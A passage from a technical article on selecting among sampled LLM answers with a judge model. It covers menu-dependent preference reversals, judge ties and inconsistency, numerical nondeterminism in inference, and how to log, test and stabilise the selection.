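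Combining the vote with the judge's ranking gave the best results. The researchers gave the eight ranked candidates weights such as 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1, and added up the weights for each answer. Suppose the top candidate answers 12, the next two answer 15, and the other five all give different answers. Then 15 wins by 85 to 64. If the third candidate had answered 20 instead, 12 would have won by 64 to 49. The rule can therefore reverse its choice when one losing candidate replaces another. With these or somewhat steeper weights, it was right 70.8–71.0% of the time, more often than either the vote or the judge's first choice.

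Most of that gain over the vote came from the judge's ranking, and counting agreement added only about two points to the judge's own accuracy. The balance could be different in ordinary best-of-n selection, where the samples are repeated draws from one prompt. Here, each prompt had the generator consider a different answer option, to make the samples more varied.

### What a worse candidate can reveal

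Some researchers also defend the attraction and compromise effects in people as reasonable inference. Kamenica's *Contextual Inference in Markets* (2008) shows that rational consumers can exhibit a compromise effect because a firm's product range gives them useful information. For example, a customer who knows little about cameras but has average needs might reasonably buy the middle model, assuming that the shop stocks what its customers want. In *The Role of Inference in Context Effects* (1997), Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt measured what people inferred from the available products and estimated that inference alone would produce about two-thirds of the average context effect.

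This defence doesn't apply well to sampled answers, because it depends on a seller having chosen the range with buyers in mind. A generator draws its candidates at random, so one very cautious reply is little evidence of how cautious the user wants the advice to be.

*Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) explains why the other options can matter even without a seller. It assumes that people can estimate each option's overall value, and tell which option is higher on each attribute, but only roughly in both cases. The choice with the highest expected value then depends on all the options, which produces attraction, compromise and similarity effects. In the model, people who use both kinds of information do better on average than people who use only the value estimates.

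As a simplified example, suppose a judge thinks the quality of A and B is each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so both have an expected quality of 0.5. If A turns out to be better than a third answer drawn from the same range, A's expected quality rises to 0.67, because good answers win more comparisons than bad ones. B's stays at 0.5, so the judge should now prefer A.

The inference works only if the third answer's quality is independent of A's. A truncated copy of A is worse than A no matter how good A is, so beating it is no evidence that A is good. Experimenters design the classic decoy to be slightly worse than its target, so it is closer to the truncated copy than to an independent sample. An attraction effect might therefore be a good habit that fails when someone has built the menu to exploit it.

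Evidence from people doesn't settle how much of the effect is inference. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, found that the attraction effect persists when the choice has consequences but disappears when the options differ greatly in expected value. Weak evidence would produce this pattern, but so would any small bias. *Learning What to Want* proposes a sharper test. If people learned something lasting about two options from a third, they should remember it once the third is gone, and the reversal shouldn't happen again with the same options. The paper cites experiments in which reversals did recur, which counts against the idea that people are gradually discovering fixed values. It counts less against the account from Howes and colleagues, in which people could be making new rough estimates each time.

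### Using the candidates or solving the problem again

A judge that reasons before it picks could also solve the problem itself and choose whichever candidate matches its answer. A correct pick would then not show that the judge had learned anything by comparing candidates. Farmanfarmaian studied a closely related task, in which a model reads four candidate solutions and writes its own answer. As a control, the same model solved the problem with no candidates in the prompt. The test used 472 sets of candidates for problems from two contests.

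| Correct candidates among the four | Accuracy with candidates | Accuracy without candidates | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

With two or more correct candidates, the model did far better than when it started afresh, so it was using them. But a simple vote scored seven points higher than the model, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain with one correct candidate was also too uncertain to rely on. With no correct candidates, the model did worse than when it started afresh. It also wrote about 1,700 tokens on average, compared with 8,300 for a fresh attempt, which suggests that it was leaning on the existing solutions instead of working through the problem again.

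Even wrong candidates can contain useful information. In an artificial task, the right answer was the sum of two numbers, and each number appeared in a different wrong candidate. The model found the sum 77% of the time with the candidates and never without them.

But text that contained no useful information also influenced the model. Farmanfarmaian replaced the four wrong candidates with solutions to other problems, matched for length. Accuracy was 16 points lower than with no candidates, and 104 of the 192 wrong answers were answers to one of those other problems, so the model wasn't weighing evidence. The model was small and could write any answer. A selector can only return one of the candidates, but irrelevant text could still affect which one it picks.

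### Telling evidence from distraction

These cases suggest that a selector's preference between A and B should change with a third candidate only if that candidate changes what a careful reader would believe about A or B. It shouldn't change merely because the third candidate makes one of them look better by contrast, makes the prompt longer or moves them to different positions. By this standard, the remark about spare parts justifies a switch, but a truncated copy of A doesn't. A new fee in the median task also justifies a switch, because it changes which tool a careful reader would believe to be the median.

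The size of the change matters too. In the example with 12 and 15, one agreeing sample should raise the log-odds of 15 by ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats. A judge that shifted by only 0.1 nats would be nearly independent of the menu, but this would be a fault because it would be ignoring most of the evidence. A shift much larger than 0.92 nats would also be a fault, even though it is in the right direction.

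To separate the effect of evidence from that of distraction, an experimenter could save replies A and B and a weak third reply that contains one true fact counting against A. In the baseline menu, a neutral sentence of the same length replaces that fact. The experimenter then repeats the calls, balances the order of the candidates, and measures how far the odds of choosing A over B move from the baseline in three other conditions.

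| Third candidate | Note before the list | Shift expected from evidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reply with the fact | None | Towards B |
| Weak reply with the neutral sentence | States the fact | Towards B, by the same amount |
| Reply to a different prompt, same length | None | None |

The note takes the place of memory, which a language model doesn't have between separate calls. It gives the judge the fact without putting it in a rival answer. If the reply with the fact shifted the odds by 0.6 nats and the note shifted them by 0.4, about two-thirds of the effect would be due to the fact, assuming the judge trusts the note as much as the reply. Any shift caused by the reply to a different prompt would be distraction.

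Agreement needs a different test, because the same reply can be strong evidence or no evidence, depending on how it was produced. The experimenter could add a third reply that agrees with B and tell the judge either that the model wrote it independently or that an editor paraphrased B. A careful reader would favour B more in the first case but not in the second. A judge that shifted towards B equally in both cases would be responding to repetition.

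For questions with an answer key, the experimenter can also check whether the reversals help. Suppose adding a third candidate switches 100 picks from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If 70 of them switch from wrong to right, the judge is probably getting useful information from the new candidate. If only 50 do, the reversals make the output less stable without making it more accurate.

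## Reproducing a selected answer

Someone who sends the boiler question twice may get advice to repair the boiler the first time and to replace it the second. Menu dependence is one of several possible explanations. Even a selector without menu dependence can return a different kind of answer in more than half of reruns.

### Why a second run can deliver a different answer

| Source of variation | What differs in the second run | How to hold it fixed |
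|---|---|---|
| New samples | The texts on the menu | Store the candidates and reuse them |
| New order | The positions of the same texts | Store the order |
| Menu dependence | The preference between two texts that are on both menus | Keep the other candidates the same |
| Noisy or tied selector | The verdict on an identical prompt | Combine many verdicts and fix the tie-break |
| Numerical differences | Rounding errors in the model's scores | Use software whose results don't depend on server load |
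| Changed model version | The generator or the judge | Request a fixed version and record it |

One source of variation can trigger another. For example, a rounding error can change one word in candidate D, which changes the rest of D, and a menu-dependent selector may then switch from A to B. With agents, differences also build up from step to step. Bhandari and colleagues' agents took about forty turns per attempt. If each turn had a 95% chance of repeating the earlier pick, all forty picks would match in about 13% of reruns.

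A new model version can also change a judge's default settings. According to Anthropic's migration guide, a request that doesn't mention reasoning runs without it on Claude Opus 4.8 and with it on Claude Opus 5. An engineer who changed only the model's name in such a request would therefore also switch on reasoning.

### Disagreement with a perfect selector

Suppose a generator writes three kinds of answer. Half of its samples are of the worst kind, 30% are of the middle kind and 20% are of the best kind. The selector is perfect, so it always delivers the best kind on the menu. With n candidates, it delivers

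the best kind with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ,
the middle kind with probability 0.8ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ,
the worst kind with probability 0.5ⁿ.

With n = 4, these come to 59%, 35% and 6%. Two independent runs return the same kind with probability 0.59² + 0.35² + 0.06², or about 47%. With n = 16, the best kind is almost always on the menu, and two runs return the same kind about 95% of the time.

Now suppose the selector is menu-dependent. On 10% of the menus that include both the best and the middle kind, the mix of candidates leads it to pick the middle kind. The last column shows how often two runs then agree.

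| Candidates | Perfect selector delivers the best kind | Two runs agree, perfect selector | Two runs agree, menu-dependent selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 36% | 34% | 35% |
| 4 | 59% | 47% | 46% |
| 8 | 83% | 72% | 63% |
| 16 | 97% | 95% | 78% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 82% |

With four candidates, menu dependence barely affects agreement, because most disagreement comes from chance differences in which candidates are sampled. With sixteen, it lowers agreement by 17 points. If the 10% rate stays the same on larger menus, agreement cannot exceed 1 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 82%.

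A selector that ignored the other candidates but picked the middle kind at random 10% of the time would produce the same last column. Comparing complete runs therefore can't distinguish menu dependence from noise, but rerunning the selector on a stored menu can. If both kinds are on that menu, the menu-dependent selector makes the same pick every time, while two runs of the noisy selector give different picks 18% of the time.

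Agreement is also a poor measure of quality. With four candidates, a selector that always picked the worst kind of answer on the menu would pick the same kind again 88% of the time, far more often than the perfect selector, because bad answers are common here. Two answers of the same kind may also differ in every sentence.

### Ties and inconsistent judges

Real judges are far from perfect, and the common check of correlating their scores with reference scores over a whole dataset hides this. In Landesberg's test with four answers per prompt, that correlation was 0.47, but among answers to the same prompt it was only 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. A judge that gave 90 to every answer to an easy prompt and 50 to every answer to a hard one could have a high overall correlation, but it would be useless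 for choosing among four answers to one prompt.

Best-of-n depends on the weaker correlation, which is why the judge captured only 21% of the possible improvement. Ties in 67% of comparisons made this worse. Landesberg's example has four answers with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system picks one at random. The expected quality is then 0.74, and two runs on the same menu select the same answer only a quarter of the time, even without menu dependence.

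The four answers in that test came from two models and several sets of instructions. In a pilot closer to ordinary use, Landesberg drew four samples from one model for each of 24 prompts and had GPT-4.1-mini grade them. About 69% of comparisons were ties, and the judge captured only 2.2% of the possible improvement, though the pilot is too small for that figure to be reliable. Judges also vary widely. On 500 of the original prompts, GPT-5.2 captured 69.4% of the possible improvement and Llama 3.3 70B captured 18.6%.

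Judges that compare answers directly seldom declare ties, but their verdicts can change when they repeat the comparison. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the task. On a task with exactly that rate, two runs would disagree about 23.5% of the time. The median rate across tasks was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but more than a quarter of the tasks had rates above 20%.

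A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts about 87% of the time. The majority of three verdicts matched it 90% of the time, but 95% agreement required eleven. On the less stable half of the tasks, 90% agreement required fifteen verdicts, and on the hardest of them even 50 were not enough for 95%.

These rates overstate random variation because Yagubyan randomised which answer came first. A judge that favoured the first answer would change its verdict with the order, even if it always gave the same verdict on an identical prompt. Yagubyan also chose answers of similar quality, and both judges are small, older models. But sampled answers are often close in quality too, so the unstable tasks may be more relevant to best-of-n.

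### What seeds and temperature zero fix

A seed is a number that starts the software's random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence of random draws. Each candidate needs its own seed, because n samples with the same prompt and seed would be n copies of one answer. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws, which can suit a selector but not a generator, whose candidates need to vary.

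Both settings work only if the model computes the same scores each time, and on a shared server it often doesn't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation at temperature zero to server load. A server processes requests from several users in one batch, and its software splits up long sums differently depending on the batch's size. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that even if the computation is deterministic for a given batch, a user can get different results because their request may be in a different batch each time.

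Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs matched word for word less than 8% of the time. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so answers can differ in wording but agree in substance.

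Even a very low rate of changed tokens affects most long answers. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same texts through a small Qwen model alone and in a batch of 32. The top-scoring token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%, while running the texts alone a second time changed none. At a rate of 0.19%, a 1,000-token answer would have an 85% chance of at least one change. All 62 changes occurred where the scores of the top two tokens were within 0.05 of each other.

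A judge that answers with only a candidate's number can change its pick in this way only when it generates that number, and mostly when two candidates are nearly tied. A thousand tokens of reasoning before the answer would add a thousand more points where the text can diverge, although different reasoning can still lead to the same pick.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much accuracy varied when they ran four models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format bfloat16, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy didn't vary. For two models that don't write long reasoning, the standard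 deviation in bfloat16 was under 2 points.

In one pair of runs, Yuan and colleagues found that the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first run, but "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% in the second. The log-odds between the two words shifted by about 0.125 nats, as much as in the clearest cases in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, where the third answer had changed. Numerical errors should mostly cancel out in an average over many prompts, but on a single prompt an engineer could easily mistake such an error for menu dependence.

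These errors also matter above temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats them as shifts in the token probabilities. A fixed seed keeps the random draw the same, but these shifts can move the boundary between two tokens' shares of the probability past that draw, so that the same draw selects a different token.

Commercial services offer only limited control over reproducibility. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes outputs with a fixed seed as "(mostly) deterministic". Responses include a fingerprint of the serving setup, which OpenAI may change a few times a year. Microsoft warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match. Users in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* report that OpenAI has deprecated the setting in one API and left it out of the newer one. Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature on Claude Opus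 4.7 and Claude Opus 5, so a judge built on those models can't run at temperature zero.

People who run their own servers can remove most numerical variation with some loss of speed. All 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers were identical when its software added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In a separate speed test, this software increased the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 to 42 seconds. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), serving frameworks have begun to adopt this approach. Computing in 32-bit numbers also removed every changed token in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test, but it used about twice the memory and computation. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens with the fast computation, then checks them against a repeatable computation.

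An engineer should check such a fix at the text lengths and loads the system will handle. In one model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no numerical differences with texts of 512 tokens, but found some with texts of 384 tokens in batches of 8 and 16. Even a fully deterministic system repeats its answer only if the prompt is identical, so a user who adds a comma may get a new set of candidates.

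### Testing a selector on stored candidates

To measure menu dependence, an engineer takes several hundred prompts and stores, for each one, a menu of four candidates and a few spare samples from the same generator. The noise floor is how often the model's pick changes between repeated calls with the same menu in the same order.

| Test | What stays the same | What the flips include |
|---|---|---|
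| Repeat the call | Menu and order | The noise floor |
| Shuffle the list | Menu | The floor and order effects |
| Remove each loser | The other candidates and their relative order | The floor, menu dependence and effects of a shorter list |
| Replace each loser with a spare sample | The other candidates and their positions | The floor and menu dependence |
| Draw a new menu | Prompt and settings | All sources except a new model version |

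The removal test checks contraction consistency, and the replacement test is the boiler example. Several precautions keep the comparison fair:

- Mix the calls for different tests together, so that a busy period on the server affects them all equally.
- Identify the losers from one set of runs and count flips in another. Otherwise, a lucky win in the first set will look like a reversal later.
- Count only picks among the candidates that both menus share. If a spare sample wins, it may simply be the best answer, so report those cases separately.
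- Compare runs in which the shared candidates appear in the same order.

Let d(M, N) be the share of cases in which a run on menu M and a run on menu N give different picks. The flips above the floor are

excess = d(M, N) − [d(M, M) + d(N, N)]/2.

Suppose A and B are the only shared candidates that ever win, and the selector picks A with probability p on M and p′ on N. The excess is then exactly (p − p′)². For example, if the selector picks A 70% of the time on one menu and 50% on the other, runs on different menus disagree 50% of the time. Repeated runs on the same menu disagree 42% of the time for the first menu and 50% for the second, an average of 46%. The excess is 4 percentage points, the square of the 20-point shift. Reporting the raw 50% would greatly overstate the menu's influence, while the 4-point excess may look negligible unless the report also gives the size of the shift.

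An excess this small takes many prompts to detect. With one comparison of each kind per prompt, it would take about 530 prompts for a flip rate of 14% to be two standard errors above a floor of 10%. If the engineer runs each menu twice through a set of orders that puts every candidate in every position once, the original menu takes 8 calls, the three menus with a loser removed take 18, and the three with a loser replaced take 24. The total is 50 calls per prompt, or 25,000 for 500 prompts. The engineer can save calls by leaving out the removal test, since the replacement test also keeps the list the same length.

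### What a log must contain

The most useful part of a log is the text of every candidate, including the rejected ones. Without it, you may not be able to rerun the selector on the same menu, because even the original seeds may not reproduce the texts. The texts take little space. At OpenAI's rule of thumb of four characters per token, eight candidates of 1,000 tokens take about 32 kilobytes, so a million requests would take about 32 gigabytes.

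To replay the selection, an engineer also needs

- the exact prompt that the selector received, with the order and labels of the candidates;
- the selector's raw output and every score before rounding or rescaling;
- the random draws that settled ties, and the bracket if there was a tournament;
- any candidates that the system merged, shortened or dropped before selection;
- the version of the selector and of the code that combines its verdicts;
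- the settings that the model provider received, including the temperature and any seed.

The exact prompt matters because small changes in wording can affect the result. When Yagubyan gave the two judges a reworded prompt with the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

The settings in an engineer's code may differ from those that reach the model. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes a fault in the company's agent software. The code treated a temperature of 0 as if the user had left it blank, so the request ran at the provider's default, near 1. A log of the user's settings would still have shown 0 for those calls.

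The log should also include the name of the model that answered, which may not be the one requested. If a developer uses Anthropic's automatic fallback, another model can answer when Claude Opus 5 refuses a request. Some information isn't available to log. Claude Opus 5 omits the text of its reasoning from the response by default, and developers can request only a summary. Users of hosted models also can't normally find out the batch size. With a stored menu, they can repeat the selector's task, but they may not get the same verdict.

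Regenerating the candidates requires the generator's version and settings, the seed for each candidate, and the same hardware, number format and software. For most purposes, the stored texts are enough.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Variation it removes or reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring | Order effects and menu dependence | One call per candidate, and sometimes accuracy |
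| Finer scores | Ties | Several gradings per candidate |
| Removing exact duplicates | Extra chances for repeated texts | Loss of evidence from agreement |
| Permutation voting | Order effects and some noise | Typically three to seven times as many calls |
| Voting over fresh pools | Luck in sampling, menu dependence and noise | A complete run for each pool |
| Larger n | Luck in sampling | More samples and a longer list to judge |

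Separate scoring prevents menu dependence only if the system doesn't rescale or combine the scores within the batch. It can reduce accuracy, as it did on Rajput and colleagues' yes/no questions, but the effect varies. Landesberg's judge did much better with direct comparison when there were only two answers. But when GPT-4.1-mini compared all six pairs among four answers, it captured only 12.3% of the possible improvement, against 26.2% with four separate grades, and used 2.4 times as many tokens. In a 40-prompt pilot, GPT-5 also did better with separate grades, 79.8% to 68.6%.

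A finer scale isn't enough to prevent ties, since GPT-5 could have used 101 different scores and used about twenty. Averaging repeated grades prevents more of them. When Landesberg had the judge grade each answer five times on 500 prompts, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%. But accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so breaking the ties seldom led to a better pick. A simulated version that regraded only the top two candidates, and only when their scores were close, achieved most of that gain, reaching 51.0% with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

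Fewer ties don't guarantee a repeatable pick either. Yagubyan's judges also graded each answer separately, and repeated grades of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a ten-point scale. If each answer's score is the average of five grades, the difference between two scores would have a standard deviation of 0.38. The typical gap between the two answers was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, so a second set of five grades could easily reverse their order. An engineer who only wants the same menu to produce the same pick can store the grades and break ties by a fixed property of the text, which takes almost no extra work.

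Removing exact duplicates also takes little compute, but the number of copies can be evidence that an answer is correct. The system can keep that evidence by recording the count before it removes the duplicates.

Permutation voting shows the same menu to the judge in several orders and combines the verdicts. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, using 300 questions with four answers each. The judge had to pick the most factually reliable answer, and it scored all four in each of seven orders. An answer's final score was weighted 50% on its average score, 25% on its average rank, 20% on how often it came top and 5% on whether it expressed suitable uncertainty.

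Combining three complete rounds of seven orders, or 21 calls per question, raised accuracy from 86.00% to 91.33% with GPT-5.4 as the judge and from 86.33% to 89.67% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A single round of seven gave 89.33% and 88.00%, respectively, and GPT-5.4 reached 89.33% with three orders. Seven calls with the list in its original order gave 86.00% and 86.67%, almost the same as one call, so the benefit came from changing the order. For Claude, 17 picks improved and 7 got worse, which could be chance.

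Huang and colleagues measured accuracy, not how often two complete runs agree. Using all 24 orders of four candidates would remove order as a source of variation, but eight candidates have 40,320 orders. Voting over orders also leaves menu dependence in place, since every order contains the same candidates. In Xie and Alanwar's batching experiment, more than half of the changed decisions remained after a vote over nine orders.

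Voting over fresh pools can reduce menu dependence because each pool has different rejected candidates. The system draws several pools, picks a winner from each and delivers the most common winner. This requires answers that can match, such as numbers, and it can give less agreement between runs than a single pool when there are few samples. In the earlier example, with three kinds of answer and a selector that prefers the middle kind to the best on 10% of menus, one pool of twelve samples gives 73% agreement. A vote over three pools of four gives only 49%, with a random draw if all three winners differ. With 48 samples, the vote does better, giving 92% agreement with three pools of sixteen, compared with 82% for one pool of 48.

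Small pools often lack the best kind of answer, and voting can't make up for that. Once each pool is large enough to contain it, the remaining disagreement comes from the selector, and the vote can correct reversals that happen in only one of the three pools. If the selector makes the same mistake on most menus, the vote will repeat it and the runs will agree on a wrong answer.

When a prompt is repeated exactly, a system can avoid all of this overhead by storing the answer it delivered and returning it again. Every later user then gets whichever answer the first run produced, even if most other runs would have produced a better one.
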